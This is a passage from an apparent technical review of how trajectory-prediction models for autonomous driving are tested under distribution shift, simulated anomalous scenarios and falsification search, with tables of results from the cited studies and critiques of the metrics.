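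For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people look at each Waymo scene and mark every road user that might influence the recording vehicle. Road users marked by at least one person counted as relevant, and they made up 13 percent of road users on average. The researchers deleted the rest from the scenes and had predictors forecast the recording vehicle's path. Deleting a car in a distant car park, for example, should not change the forecast.

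The average error of six model variants rose by only 2 to 8 percent. This understates the effect, because for one of the models, MultiPath++, the error fell in 43 percent of cases, and the falls cancelled out many of the rises. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the change in each case, whatever its direction:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|E_i^{\text{altered}}-E_i^{\text{original}}\right|$$

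By this measure, the error changed by 25 to 38 percent of its original value. In most cases it hardly changed, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as eight. In one scene, the SceneTransformer model stopped predicting the right turn that the vehicle went on to make. Models with similar accuracy also differed in sensitivity. MultiPath++ and Wayformer started with errors of 0.38 and 0.39 metres, which changed by 38 and 26 percent respectively.

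Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models infer where the road is from other vehicles, even though the models are also given a map. Some predictions made after the deletions did not follow the road layout. Another possible reason is that nearly empty streets are rare in the training data, which would make the altered scenes unfamiliar as well as simpler.

### ControlledShifts

Navarro and colleagues published ControlledShifts in August 2026 to bring such tests into one framework. It divides an existing dataset $\mathcal{S}$ using two functions. The characterisation function $c:\mathcal{S}\to\mathcal{E}$ describes each scenario with one or more numbers. The splitting function $f:\mathcal{E}\to\{\text{seen},\text{unseen}\}$ then uses this description to assign the scenario to the seen or unseen set. Models are trained and validated only on the seen set, then tested on the unseen one. Because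 all the scenarios come from the same dataset, the recording format and quality stay the same.

They applied this to about 45,000 Waymo scenarios in three ways, each time using 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing.

- BackgroundAgents uses the labels from *Causal Agents*. Here $c$ counts the irrelevant road users in a scene, and $f$ holds out the 15 percent of scenes with the most. The researchers then delete those road users from the held-out scenes.
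- EgoSafeShift gives each scene a score for how much risk it holds for the ego vehicle, and holds out the top 15 percent.
- Environments turns each map into a graph and summarises the graph's shape as a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the maps into ten groups, and $f$ holds out the groups that are most distinct from the rest.

Navarro and colleagues expected the maps held out in the Environments set to be less varied than the training maps. The held-out maps are mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, so unfamiliar maps are not always harder. None of the three sets was chosen specifically for anomalous manoeuvres, though risky scenes may contain more of them.

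The table gives the final error in metres for the best of six predictions, first on the validation scenes from the seen set and then on the unseen set. The naive model is the paper's small reference network, which receives only the ego vehicle's past motion.

| Model | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 → 12.76 (+12%) | 10.96 → 11.29 (+3%) | 8.04 → 7.68 (−5%) |
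| AutoBot | 2.63 → 3.34 (+27%) | 2.76 → 3.35 (+21%) | 2.53 → 3.46 (+37%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 → 5.45 (+23%) | 3.83 → 4.14 (+8%) | 3.88 → 4.56 (+17%) |
| Wayformer | 2.43 → 2.94 (+21%) | 2.11 → 2.36 (+11%) | 2.72 → 2.93 (+8%) |
| MTR | 3.24 → 3.93 (+21%) | 3.19 → 3.52 (+11%) | 3.24 → 3.49 (+8%) |

When the researchers split the scenarios at random instead, the final error differed by about 1 percent or less for every model. The larger changes in the table therefore come mainly from how they chose the held-out scenes.

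EgoSafeShift had a bigger effect on predicted collisions than on distance errors. MTR's collision rate rose from 5.5 to 7.0 percent, Wayformer's from 5.2 to 6.6 and SceneTransformer's from 6.4 to 7.8, while the naive model's rose only from 4.9 to 5.3. AutoBot's rate rose from 2.2 to 3.2 percent, which was the largest relative increase (45 percent) but still left it with the lowest rate. AutoBot was therefore the least robust model when measured by relative increase, but the most robust when measured by the collision rate itself.

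### The quality and stability scores

Navarro and colleagues condense these results into two scores. Both start from the ratio of a reference error to the predictor's error, so a ratio above 1 means that the predictor did better than the reference. For a split $b$ and a set $\mathcal{M}$ of five measures (minADE, minFDE, Brier-minFDE, miss rate and collision rate), the score is

$$r_b=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\sqrt{\rho^{(m)}_{b,\text{seen}}\;\rho^{(m)}_{b,\text{unseen}}},\qquad \rho^{(m)}=\frac{m_{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{predictor}}}.$$

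For quality, the reference is the naive model on the same split. For stability, it is the predictor's own result under the random split.

The BackgroundAgents results show why they wanted both. MTR's minFDE rises by 21 percent, from 3.237 to 3.925 metres. The naive model's rises by only 12 percent, from 11.364 to 12.758 metres, so it degrades less, yet its error on the unseen scenes is still more than three times as large as MTR's. For this one measure, MTR's quality ratio is

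$$\sqrt{\frac{11.364}{3.237}\times\frac{12.758}{3.925}}=\sqrt{3.51\times3.25}\approx3.38.$$

MTR kept most of its advantage, which shrank from 3.51 to 3.25. Its quality score over all five measures is lower, at 2.51, partly because its predictions collide with other road users more often than the naive model's.

The next table gives quality and then stability for each model. The last column is the average of the three shifted splits.

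| Model | Random split | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.19 | 1.00 / 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 2.76 / 1.00 | 2.46 / 0.82 | 2.29 / 0.79 | 2.10 / 0.92 | 2.28 / 0.84 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.84 / 1.00 | 1.85 / 0.92 | 1.98 / 1.02 | 1.46 / 0.98 | 1.76 / 0.97 |
| Wayformer | 3.03 / 1.00 | 3.10 / 0.92 | 3.26 / 1.03 | 2.02 / 0.89 | 2.80 / 0.95 |
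| MTR | 2.31 / 1.00 | 2.51 / 0.99 | 2.36 / 0.97 | 1.84 / 1.01 | 2.24 / 0.99 |

An average of familiar and unfamiliar cases is a doubtful measure of robustness. A predictor eleven times better than the naive model in familiar scenes, but no better in unfamiliar ones, would get a quality ratio of 3.3, almost the same as MTR's 3.38. Navarro and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it penalises such an imbalance, and 3.3 is indeed lower than the ordinary mean of 6, but the score still doesn't show that the predictor has lost its advantage in unfamiliar scenes. Wayformer has a quality of 3.03 under the random split, which has no distribution shift, and 3.10 under BackgroundAgents, so quality seems to measure mostly general accuracy.

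Stability can also be misleading. Wayformer's final error rises by 11 percent between the seen and unseen scenes of EgoSafeShift, yet its stability is 1.03, which suggests a slight improvement. Removing the riskiest scenes made the seen set easier, and Wayformer's error on it was 8 percent lower than under the random split. In the stability score, this lower error offset the higher error on the unseen scenes.

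MTR's stability of 0.99 under BackgroundAgents is also misleading. Its score of 1.23 for collision rate pulls the average up from 0.93, the average for the other four measures. The collision rate fell from 5.7 to 3.5 percent on the unseen scenes, probably in part because the researchers had deleted many of the road users MTR could have collided with.

The naive model's final error is about a quarter lower under Environments than under the random split, on both seen and unseen scenes. This is odd because both splits divide the same scenarios. Each model was trained only once per split, so the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs. A better naive model lowers every other model's quality score, and all four of the others have their worst scores under Environments.

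A better measure of robustness would be the ratio on the unseen scenes alone, reported next to the ratio on the seen ones. Readers can calculate both from the published errors. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference is an open problem. They preferred a learned model to constant velocity, which they thought was too weak to give informative comparisons.

### Scenes that could have gone wrong

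EgoSafeShift adapts a method from *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023). The method is based on the idea that a recording can look safe because someone reacted in time. If a driver slows early for a cyclist, the two never come close, and a search for near misses will overlook the scene.

SafeShift therefore estimates what would have happened if the driver had not reacted. It works out which lane the vehicle is following and moves it along that lane at its last observed speed, as if the driver were distracted. Everyone else follows their recorded path. If $x_i$ is the real path of road user $i$, $\tilde x_i$ the imagined one and $x_{-i}$ the real paths of the others, then the risk score is

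$$\text{score}_i=\max\{R(x_i,x_{-i}),\,R(\tilde x_i,x_{-i})\}.$$

The function $R$ adds up signs of danger for each road user, such as hard acceleration, a short time-to-collision and motion unlike the common patterns in the data. A scene's score combines its road users' scores, with more weight on road users near a prediction target. Stoler and colleagues held out the highest-scoring 20 percent of about 170,000 Waymo scenes, then trained MTR and an older recurrent model, A-VRNN, on the rest.

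| | Final error, seen → held out | Collisions per predicted path, seen → held out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths | – | 0.005 → 0.017 |
| MTR | 1.59 → 1.59 m | 0.044 → 0.100 |
| A-VRNN | 5.26 → 5.55 m | 0.042 → 0.099 |

In the risky scenes, MTR's final error did not change, but its predicted collisions rose by 127 percent. Measuring only distance would therefore miss the difficulty of these scenes. Some of the increase comes from the scenes themselves, since collisions along the recorded paths more than tripled, but MTR's excess over the recorded paths also grew, from 0.039 to 0.083 collisions per path.

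When Stoler and colleagues scored scenes by the recorded paths alone, MTR's collisions still rose by 115 percent, so the imagined paths contributed less than the idea behind them suggests.

As a remedy, Stoler and colleagues gave risky cases more weight in training, supplied the risk score as an input and trained the models to be less confident in predictions that led to collisions. These changes cut predicted collisions in the held-out scenes by 14 percent for MTR and 6 percent for A-VRNN. A-VRNN's distance error also fell, but MTR's final error rose from 1.59 to 1.91 metres. Stoler and colleagues call this a slight decrease in performance, though a 20 percent increase in error is a lot to accept for a 14 percent cut in collisions.

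MTR's results look quite different under EgoSafeShift, where distance error rose 11 percent and collisions rose 28 percent. This later study scored risk from the ego vehicle's point of view, used about a quarter as many scenes and trained a smaller version of MTR. Whether a model counts as robust to risky scenes thus depends a good deal on how researchers define risk.

*LongComp* (2025) holds out scenes in which a vehicle's own situation and the surrounding traffic form a new combination. It averages results across difficulty classes, which helps separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

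### Faults in the input

Some earlier work on robustness tested predictors on faulty inputs rather than unusual drivers. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) simulated three faults that they had encountered when running predictors in a real vehicle: a missing map, a target vehicle that appeared so late that the predictor had only one observation of it, and an error of 90 degrees in the last measured heading. They deliberately made the faults extreme.

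The table shows the average error in metres on Waymo data. When a model makes several predictions, the error is for the best one. Where there are two figures, the second is for a version of the model trained on both clean data and data with the same fault.

| Model | Clean data | No map | One observation | Wrong heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 → 9.37 | 23.45 → 6.30 |
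| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 → 1.59 | 3.96 → 1.75 | 18.74 → 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 → 1.81 | 2.49 → 2.40 | 20.70 → 1.31 |

The worst result was for MultiPath++ with the wrong heading, where the error rose by 1,444.8 percent. These models rotate the whole scene to line up with the target's heading before predicting, so a wrong heading turns the road and all the traffic by 90 degrees. The constant-velocity baseline does not use the heading and easily beat every learned model. However, the late-detection test somewhat favoured this baseline because it received the same clean velocity as before, while a tracker with a single observation of a car would often have only a poor estimate.

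Training on similar faults completely removed the rise in MultiPath++'s error caused by a wrong heading, but it did not help the model with late detections. The rise in error for that fault was 85.8 percent before training and 87.5 percent after, which was the largest rise for any fault after training. In one case, training also made predictions worse on clean data, as MultiPath++ became 16 percent less accurate after training without the map.

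Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues caution that this kind of training does not protect against faults nobody has thought of. They also found many individual cases in which removing the map improved the prediction, much as deleting irrelevant traffic did in *Causal Agents*.

Two newer studies test current models on the Argoverse 2 dataset. *Mind the Noise* (2026) examines how sensitive transformer predictors are to noisy data, and *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* includes errors in information that vehicles receive by radio. A predictor that passes such tests can still fail on anomalous driving, where the input data may be perfect but the vehicle's future motion is unusual.

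### From one dataset to another

Cross-dataset testing means training a model on one collection of recordings and testing it on another. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) puts three datasets into a common format with two seconds of history and a six-second horizon. The table gives MTR's Brier-minFDE, the final error plus a penalty for low confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
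|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |

Every model did best on the dataset it was trained on. Models trained on Waymo transferred best to the other datasets. Waymo's larger size doesn't fully explain this, because the datasets ranked in the same order when Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each. They attribute the result to Waymo's variety, since it has about twice the share of turns.

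Datasets also differ in how their makers detected and labelled vehicles. To limit this effect, Feng and colleagues compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan. AutoBot trained on Pittsburgh scored 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. The version trained on Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, scored 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh. Ordinary driving in one city can evidently be unfamiliar to a model trained on another.

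*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported promising results for Wayformer and MTR when trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan. However, *STEP* (2025) found that models trained on Argoverse 2 did much worse on rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. Wayformer and FJMP had been about equally accurate on Argoverse 2, but FJMP transferred much worse, a difference that their Argoverse 2 scores alone would not have revealed.

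Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, found that models trained on Waymo generalised worse than models trained on Argoverse 2, even though Waymo is the larger dataset. The models predicted the next 4.1 seconds of motion from five seconds of history. The authors' small model, EP-Q, represents paths as smooth polynomial curves. When it was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, the average error of its top-ranked prediction rose by 0.643 metres, or 78 percent. In the other direction, the error fell by 0.022 metres.

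Their figures allow a different reading once each result is set beside that of a model trained on the test dataset.

| EP-Q trained on | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.821 m | 1.464 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.139 m | 1.161 m |

Each model does worse than the other on the dataset it wasn't trained on, by 0.303 metres on Argoverse 2 and 0.318 metres on Waymo, so unfamiliar data adds about the same error in both directions. The difference in degradation arises because Argoverse 2 is harder in this set-up, even for a model trained on it. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations that fit this: Argoverse 2 is noisier, and giving Waymo scenes a longer history may have moved much of the difficult behaviour into the model's input.

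In the same study, QCNet trained on Waymo had a lower best-of-six final error than EP-Q on Waymo, 0.70 metres against 0.80. On Argoverse 2 their errors were nearly equal, at 1.21 and 1.20 metres. EP-Q therefore ranks clearly better by degradation, but the choice between the two models would make little difference to a vehicle in the new setting.

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to predict such losses. They trained a network to summarise scenes from 24 datasets as lists of numbers, then measured how well each dataset's summaries covered another's. They also trained a smaller version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on all the others, giving 552 pairs of training and test datasets. Error tended to be larger where coverage was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two rankings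 matched exactly). Coverage was very uneven. Waymo covered nuScenes far better than nuScenes covered Waymo, which is in line with Feng and colleagues' results.

The 24 datasets range from pedestrians outside a hotel to cars on German motorways, so some of that correlation probably reflects obvious differences between them. Westny and colleagues also used the raw error on the new dataset, without subtracting the error of a model trained on that dataset. Fast traffic produces larger errors in metres for any model, and comparing average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.62.

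## Writing anomalous scenarios and searching for failures

Held-out recordings test a predictor only on what drivers happened to do near a recording vehicle. To test it on a driver who turns across the ego vehicle's path with a second to spare, researchers usually have to write the scenario and run it in a simulator.

### From crash statistics to a test case

The designer first chooses a situation, often from crash statistics. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) sorts US crashes involving cars, vans and light trucks into 36 types, based on how the vehicles were moving and what made a crash imminent. The types form nine groups, such as rear-end, lane-change and crossing-path crashes. Together, the nine groups cover 94 percent of the fatal crashes and 89 percent of those reported to the police.

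Situations can also come from recordings. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021) suggest in *A Needle in a Haystack* that mining data may cover the range of traffic better than consulting experts, who may be better at identifying cases too rare to observe. The designer still has to decide what the other driver does that most drivers would not, because a crash type does not specify an anomalous manoeuvre. A rear-end crash, for example, can begin with normal braking.

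The designer then writes an abstract scenario, which describes the situation but leaves some parameters open, such as speeds, distances and timings. Fixing every parameter gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels: a description in everyday language, a machine-readable version, a "logical" version with a range for each parameter, and the concrete scenario. The designer draws values from these ranges, runs each concrete scenario and scores the predictor on the log.

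A scenario description can give the other car's exact path or only its manoeuvres. Neis and Beyerer (2024) explain in *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* that a recorded path works only on the road where it was recorded and is hard to vary consistently. An instruction such as "turn left when the ego vehicle is 20 metres away" works at many junctions, but it leaves out details such as how the driver drifts within the lane. These details could matter a lot when testing prediction, because a slight drift may be the only sign in the car's past trajectory that it is about to turn.

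Even the choice of parameters can change the result. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, took cut-ins and other manoeuvres from recordings of German motorways and simulated how four driver models would respond. They then simplified the recorded motion, for example by having a car cut in at a constant sideways speed or change lane instantaneously. This significantly affected which runs passed and which failed.

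### An oncoming car that does not yield

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight through a junction when an oncoming car turns left across its path. In pseudocode, an abstract scenario for this could be:

```
ego_speed   = any value from 7 to 12 m/s
turn_speed  = any value from 4 to 8 m/s
gap         = any value from 1 to 7 s
history_end = any value from 1 s before to 1 s after steering begins

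ego vehicle:  drive straight ahead at ego_speed
              brake if another car is less than 15 m away

oncoming car: approach the junction in the opposite direction
              when the ego vehicle is gap × ego_speed metres
              from the point where the paths cross,
              turn left at turn_speed without yielding
```

The gap largely determines whether the turn is anomalous. For example, an ego vehicle might be travelling at 10 m/s while an oncoming car needs three seconds to turn and clear the ego vehicle's lane.

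| Gap | Ego vehicle's distance when the turn begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 60 m | The car clears the lane with three seconds to spare |
| 3 s | 30 m | The car clears the lane just as the ego vehicle arrives |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | The ego vehicle must brake hard to avoid a crash |

When a car turns with a gap of 1.5 seconds, an approaching car travelling at 10 m/s is 15 metres away. Its driver covers 5 metres during a reaction time of half a second, and must then brake at 5 m/s² to stop in the remaining 10 metres. Many drivers would turn with a gap of six seconds, but very few would with 1.5. To classify a gap of three seconds as normal or anomalous, researchers would need to know how often drivers accept one at that kind of junction.

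Other settings can make the turn anomalous. The driver might cut the corner through the wrong lane, or take a tight turn at a speed few people would choose. However, turning is normal even with a short gap if the oncoming driver has a green arrow and the ego vehicle is running a red light.

Keeping ordinary turns in the range helps explain a predictor's errors. If a predictor makes equally large errors at gaps of 1.5 and 6 seconds, it probably has trouble with left turns in general. If only the short gap causes large errors, the predictor may have learned that turning cars yield. The test also needs ordinary continuations of the same histories, in which the oncoming car waits.

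### Scenic

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents the language Shah and colleagues used to describe the scenes of the Carnegie Mellon benchmark. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and the behaviour of the road users in them. For example, the line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car at a uniformly random position 20 to 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and up to 10 metres to either side. By default, the car faces along the road.

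A behaviour sets out a road user's actions over time. It can include interrupts, which suspend one action when a condition holds, so a car can follow its lane until another vehicle comes within 10 metres and then brake. The keyword `require` rules out unwanted samples. In an example from Indaheng and colleagues, a car parked at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to the road pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The program requires the two cars to start less than 20 metres apart and to be in the same lane at some point during the run.

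A program can describe anything from one exact scene to "a car on the road". Fremont and colleagues also start from a single failure and generalise it to a broader scenario. They reproduce the failure, then vary some features while holding the others fixed, to find out which ones matter. They used this method to debug a network that detects cars in images. If a predictor failed on one left turn, a designer could vary only the gap, then only the turning speed.

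*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a Scenic program for a real crash of this kind. In March 2017, in Tempe, Arizona, a human driver turning left hit an autonomous car that was going straight through the junction. Two lanes of stopped traffic hid the cars from each other until just before the impact. The researchers used the program to vary the cars' starting positions and find how much advance warning from the junction a simple controller would need to avoid the crash reliably. They did not test a trajectory predictor. The crash also shows why a description of the situation should include what the driver can see, because a driver who cannot see an approaching car has not knowingly accepted a short gap.

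### Searching with VerifAI

Running every combination of parameters would take too long, so researchers often search systematically for combinations that make the system break a stated requirement. This is called falsification, and an input that causes such a failure is called a counterexample. For a predictor, the requirement might be that the best mode ends within 1 metre of the vehicle's actual final position.

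VerifAI, a toolkit from Dreossi and colleagues, automates this search. A sampler chooses the parameter values, a simulator runs the scenario and a monitor checks the result against the requirement. The toolkit stores counterexamples in an error table for later analysis. Passive samplers choose values without using earlier results. The Halton sampler, for example, spreads its values evenly over the ranges. Active samplers use earlier results to choose the next values.

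Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added an active sampler that treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to choose between slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. The sampler divides the range of each parameter into equal buckets, which serve as the arms, and picks the bucket $j$ with the highest value of

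$$Q_j=\hat\mu_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of runs from that bucket that produced counterexamples, $T_j$ is the number of times the sampler has used the bucket, and $t$ is the number of runs so far. The first term favours buckets that have produced many failures, and the second favours buckets the sampler has rarely tried.

Suppose that after 50 runs of the left-turn scenario, gaps of one to two seconds have produced 8 counterexamples in 20 runs, and gaps of five to six seconds have produced 1 in 5. The values of $Q$ are 1.03 and 1.45, so the sampler ranks the longer gaps higher because they have been tested in fewer runs. If the counts after 200 runs are 40 in 100 and 10 in 50, the values become 0.73 and 0.66, and the sampler ranks the shorter gaps higher.

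The sampler therefore moves towards parameters that often cause failures, which may not be the ones that cause the largest errors. With a threshold of 1 metre, an error of 1.1 metres counts as much as one of 10 metres. The sampler also chooses a bucket for each parameter separately, so it may be slow to find failures that need a particular combination, such as a short gap and a slow turn.

Users can set several requirements and rank them by importance. In one of Viswanadha and colleagues' tests, the ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other vehicles at a junction. With a ranking and several simulations running in parallel, the bandit sampler found violations of all five requirements. An older active sampler, based on the cross-entropy method, found no counterexamples when the researchers counted only runs that broke all five at once.

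They also compared samplers on seven CARLA scenarios, again testing how the ego vehicle drove. The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than the Halton sampler. It found slightly fewer than the cross-entropy sampler, but its samples were more varied.

### LaneGCN in five scenarios

Indaheng and colleagues were the first to use VerifAI to test trajectory predictors. They wrote a library of 25 Scenic programs, drawing on US crash statistics, the Argoverse data and INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic. They chose situations on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts in which road users interact closely, including near-collisions.

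They then tested LaneGCN, already trained on more than 300,000 Argoverse scenes, on five of the programs. The model received two seconds of history at ten samples a second and output six modes. It predicted 1.5 seconds ahead, half the horizon of the Argoverse benchmark. For each program, the bandit sampler generated 120 concrete scenarios in four batches of 30, with predictions starting 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds into the run. A run counted as a counterexample if minADE exceeded 0.1 metres or minFDE exceeded 1 metre. The threshold for a miss was also 1 metre.

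| What the other vehicle does | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Counterexample rate | Scenario diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crosses straight ahead while the ego vehicle waits to turn right | 0.037 m | 0.15 m | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0.58 |
| 2. Crosses straight ahead while the ego vehicle turns left | 0.044 m | 0.19 m | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.54 |
| 3. Overtakes the ego vehicle and returns to its lane | 0.081 m | 0.39 m | 3.4% | 24% | 0.45 |
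| 4. Turns left across the path of the ego vehicle, which is going straight | 0.13 m | 0.74 m | 31% | 36% | 0.52 |
| 5. Turns left into the road that the ego vehicle is entering by a right turn | 0.19 m | 1.1 m | 49% | 51% | 0.56 |

These miss rates are not comparable with Argoverse results, because the horizon and the miss threshold differ. Even in the fifth scenario, the best mode was on average only 1.1 metres off at the end of the horizon. The researchers report no constant-velocity baseline, so it is unclear whether LaneGCN kept its advantage over a simpler model in the harder scenarios.

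The counterexample rate is the share of runs that were counterexamples, so it depends heavily on the thresholds. In the overtaking scenario it was 24 percent, although the miss rate was only 3.4 percent. Since the thresholds for a miss and for minFDE were the same, most of those runs must have counted as counterexamples only because their average error exceeded 10 centimetres.

Scenario diversity measures how widely the sampled parameters varied:

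$$\text{SD}=\frac{2\sum_i\sigma_i}{\sum_i L_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the values drawn for parameter $i$ and $L_i$ is the length of its range. Drawing values uniformly at random would give about 0.58. The results, from 0.45 to 0.58, are close to this, so the sampler may not have concentrated much on particular values. That would not be surprising after only 120 runs, when the second term of $Q$ is still large. The miss rates may therefore be closer to averages over the chosen ranges than to worst cases.

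In the fourth program, VerifAI varied the ego vehicle's speed (7 to 10 m/s), how hard it braked, the distance at which it began to brake (10 to 20 metres) and the other car's speed (7 to 10 m/s). Only the last directly changes the motion of the car whose path LaneGCN had to predict. The braking distance has by far the widest range, so it dominates the diversity score. A high score here therefore does not mean that the turning car behaved in many different ways.

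All five scenarios are demanding interactions, but the other driver's behaviour is not always anomalous. Driving straight across a junction, overtaking a slow car and turning left are all ordinary. In the fourth and fifth programs, however, the turning car has no instruction to yield. In the fourth, it starts 15 to 20 metres from the junction and the ego vehicle starts 20 to 25 metres away. If both kept to their target speeds, they would reach the junction within about two seconds of each other, so some of these turns would probably count as failures to yield.

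The published results do not separate turns with short gaps from turns with longer ones, so the high miss rates could just mean that LaneGCN predicts turns badly, as QCNet and MoCAR did to a lesser extent in recorded traffic. Running the same programs with gaps of one to seven seconds would help show how much of the error comes from the failure to yield.

### Other ways to produce abnormal driving

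Researchers can disturb one car in ordinary simulated traffic instead of writing a separate program for each situation. In *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in CARLA. They placed a car within about 15 metres of the ego vehicle, let it drive normally for two seconds, then changed its target speed, shifted its route sideways, or did both, with equal probability. Target speeds ranged from 0 to 30 m/s, and the route could shift by up to about 200 metres to either side. Each run ended four seconds after a collision or a departure from the road, or after ten seconds if neither happened.

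The researchers wanted to train a model that generates driving videos, so they tested neither trajectory predictors nor driving systems. However, their method would suit a test of prediction, because the two seconds of normal driving could serve as the history and an undisturbed run as a control. The extreme settings are less suitable, because steering towards a route 200 metres to one side would take a car off most city streets, which looks more like a loss of control than a driver's decision.

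Language models can write scenarios from a description. In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with recordings of urban intersections from the INTERACTION dataset and added behaviours such as sudden braking and following at a distance of half a metre. When a user describes a scene, PCASim retrieves similar examples and gives them to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which writes the scenario in a structured format. After the scenario is checked against the description, another module turns it into code for highway-env, a simulator with simplified vehicle motion.

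Zhang and colleagues built PCASim to train and test driving agents. They first trained an adversarial car to cause collisions, then held its behaviour fixed while training the ego vehicle to avoid it. Across four types of manoeuvre, collision rates fell from 57–80 percent to 24–47 percent. These figures don't directly measure prediction accuracy, because a predictor can be badly wrong without causing a collision, and an ego vehicle with no room to escape can crash despite an accurate prediction. An adversary that learns to cause crashes may also drive in ways that no person would, although the researchers smoothed its paths to make them more natural.

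*TrafficAlign* (2026) also uses language models to generate scenarios for testing whole driving models, whereas Trajectory-LLM produces data for trajectory predictors. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Trajectory-LLM turns short descriptions of traffic interactions into paths on a map, and that its dataset contains more than 240,000 samples. Other researchers change the rules that simulated drivers follow, or use optimisation to compute the path that a predictor handles worst.

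### Failure rates in a search and on the road

LaneGCN's miss rate of 49 percent does not mean that it would miss half of such turns on the road. The result depends on which scenarios the designer wrote, which ranges they set and where the sampler looked. Zhao and colleagues define the rate that matters for safety as the probability of failure per scenario,

$$\theta=\int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if concrete scenario $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and $p(x)$ describes how often $x$ occurs in real operation. A directed search draws its scenarios from a different distribution, $q(x)$, which favours failures.

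A predictor can fail much more often in a search than it would on the road. Suppose it does badly on left turns with very short gaps, which are rare on the road but common in the search.

| Type of turn | Share on the road | Share in the search | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short gap | 0.1% | 30% | 60% |
| All others | 99.9% | 70% | 5% |

The overall miss rate is 21.5 percent in the search and 5.1 percent on the road. If both distributions are known, importance sampling can correct for the difference by weighting each run by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the road distribution and $q$ is the search distribution. Each run with a very short gap then counts as 1/300 of a run and each of the others as about 1.43 runs, which brings the estimate back to 5.1 percent.

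*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely OpenPilot, a commercial driving system, is to have an accident under a model of standard traffic. Importance sampling is harder to apply to systems that make many decisions in a row. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a version for such systems that gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods in four tests.

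For anomalous driving, the main obstacle is estimating $p(x)$, because nobody has good counts of how often drivers turn with a one-second gap at a given kind of junction. The bandit sampler is also a problem because its choices depend on earlier results, so they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals only for the Halton sampler, whose choices approximate random ones. Those intervals apply to scenarios drawn from the program's ranges, which may not match real traffic.

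*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) points out that a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. Fixing many failures also may not make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such a fault would barely change the failure rate of a single vehicle, but leaving it in a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running continuously would result in about two failures a year.

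## Manoeuvres computed to make a predictor fail

A search with VerifAI varies a few settings, such as the gap and the turning speed. An algorithm can also adjust every point of a vehicle's path to find an adversarial trajectory, the drivable path that a given predictor handles worst. The method comes from computer security, where researchers imagine someone driving near an autonomous vehicle to mislead it, so the papers call the computation an attack.

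### The optimisation problem

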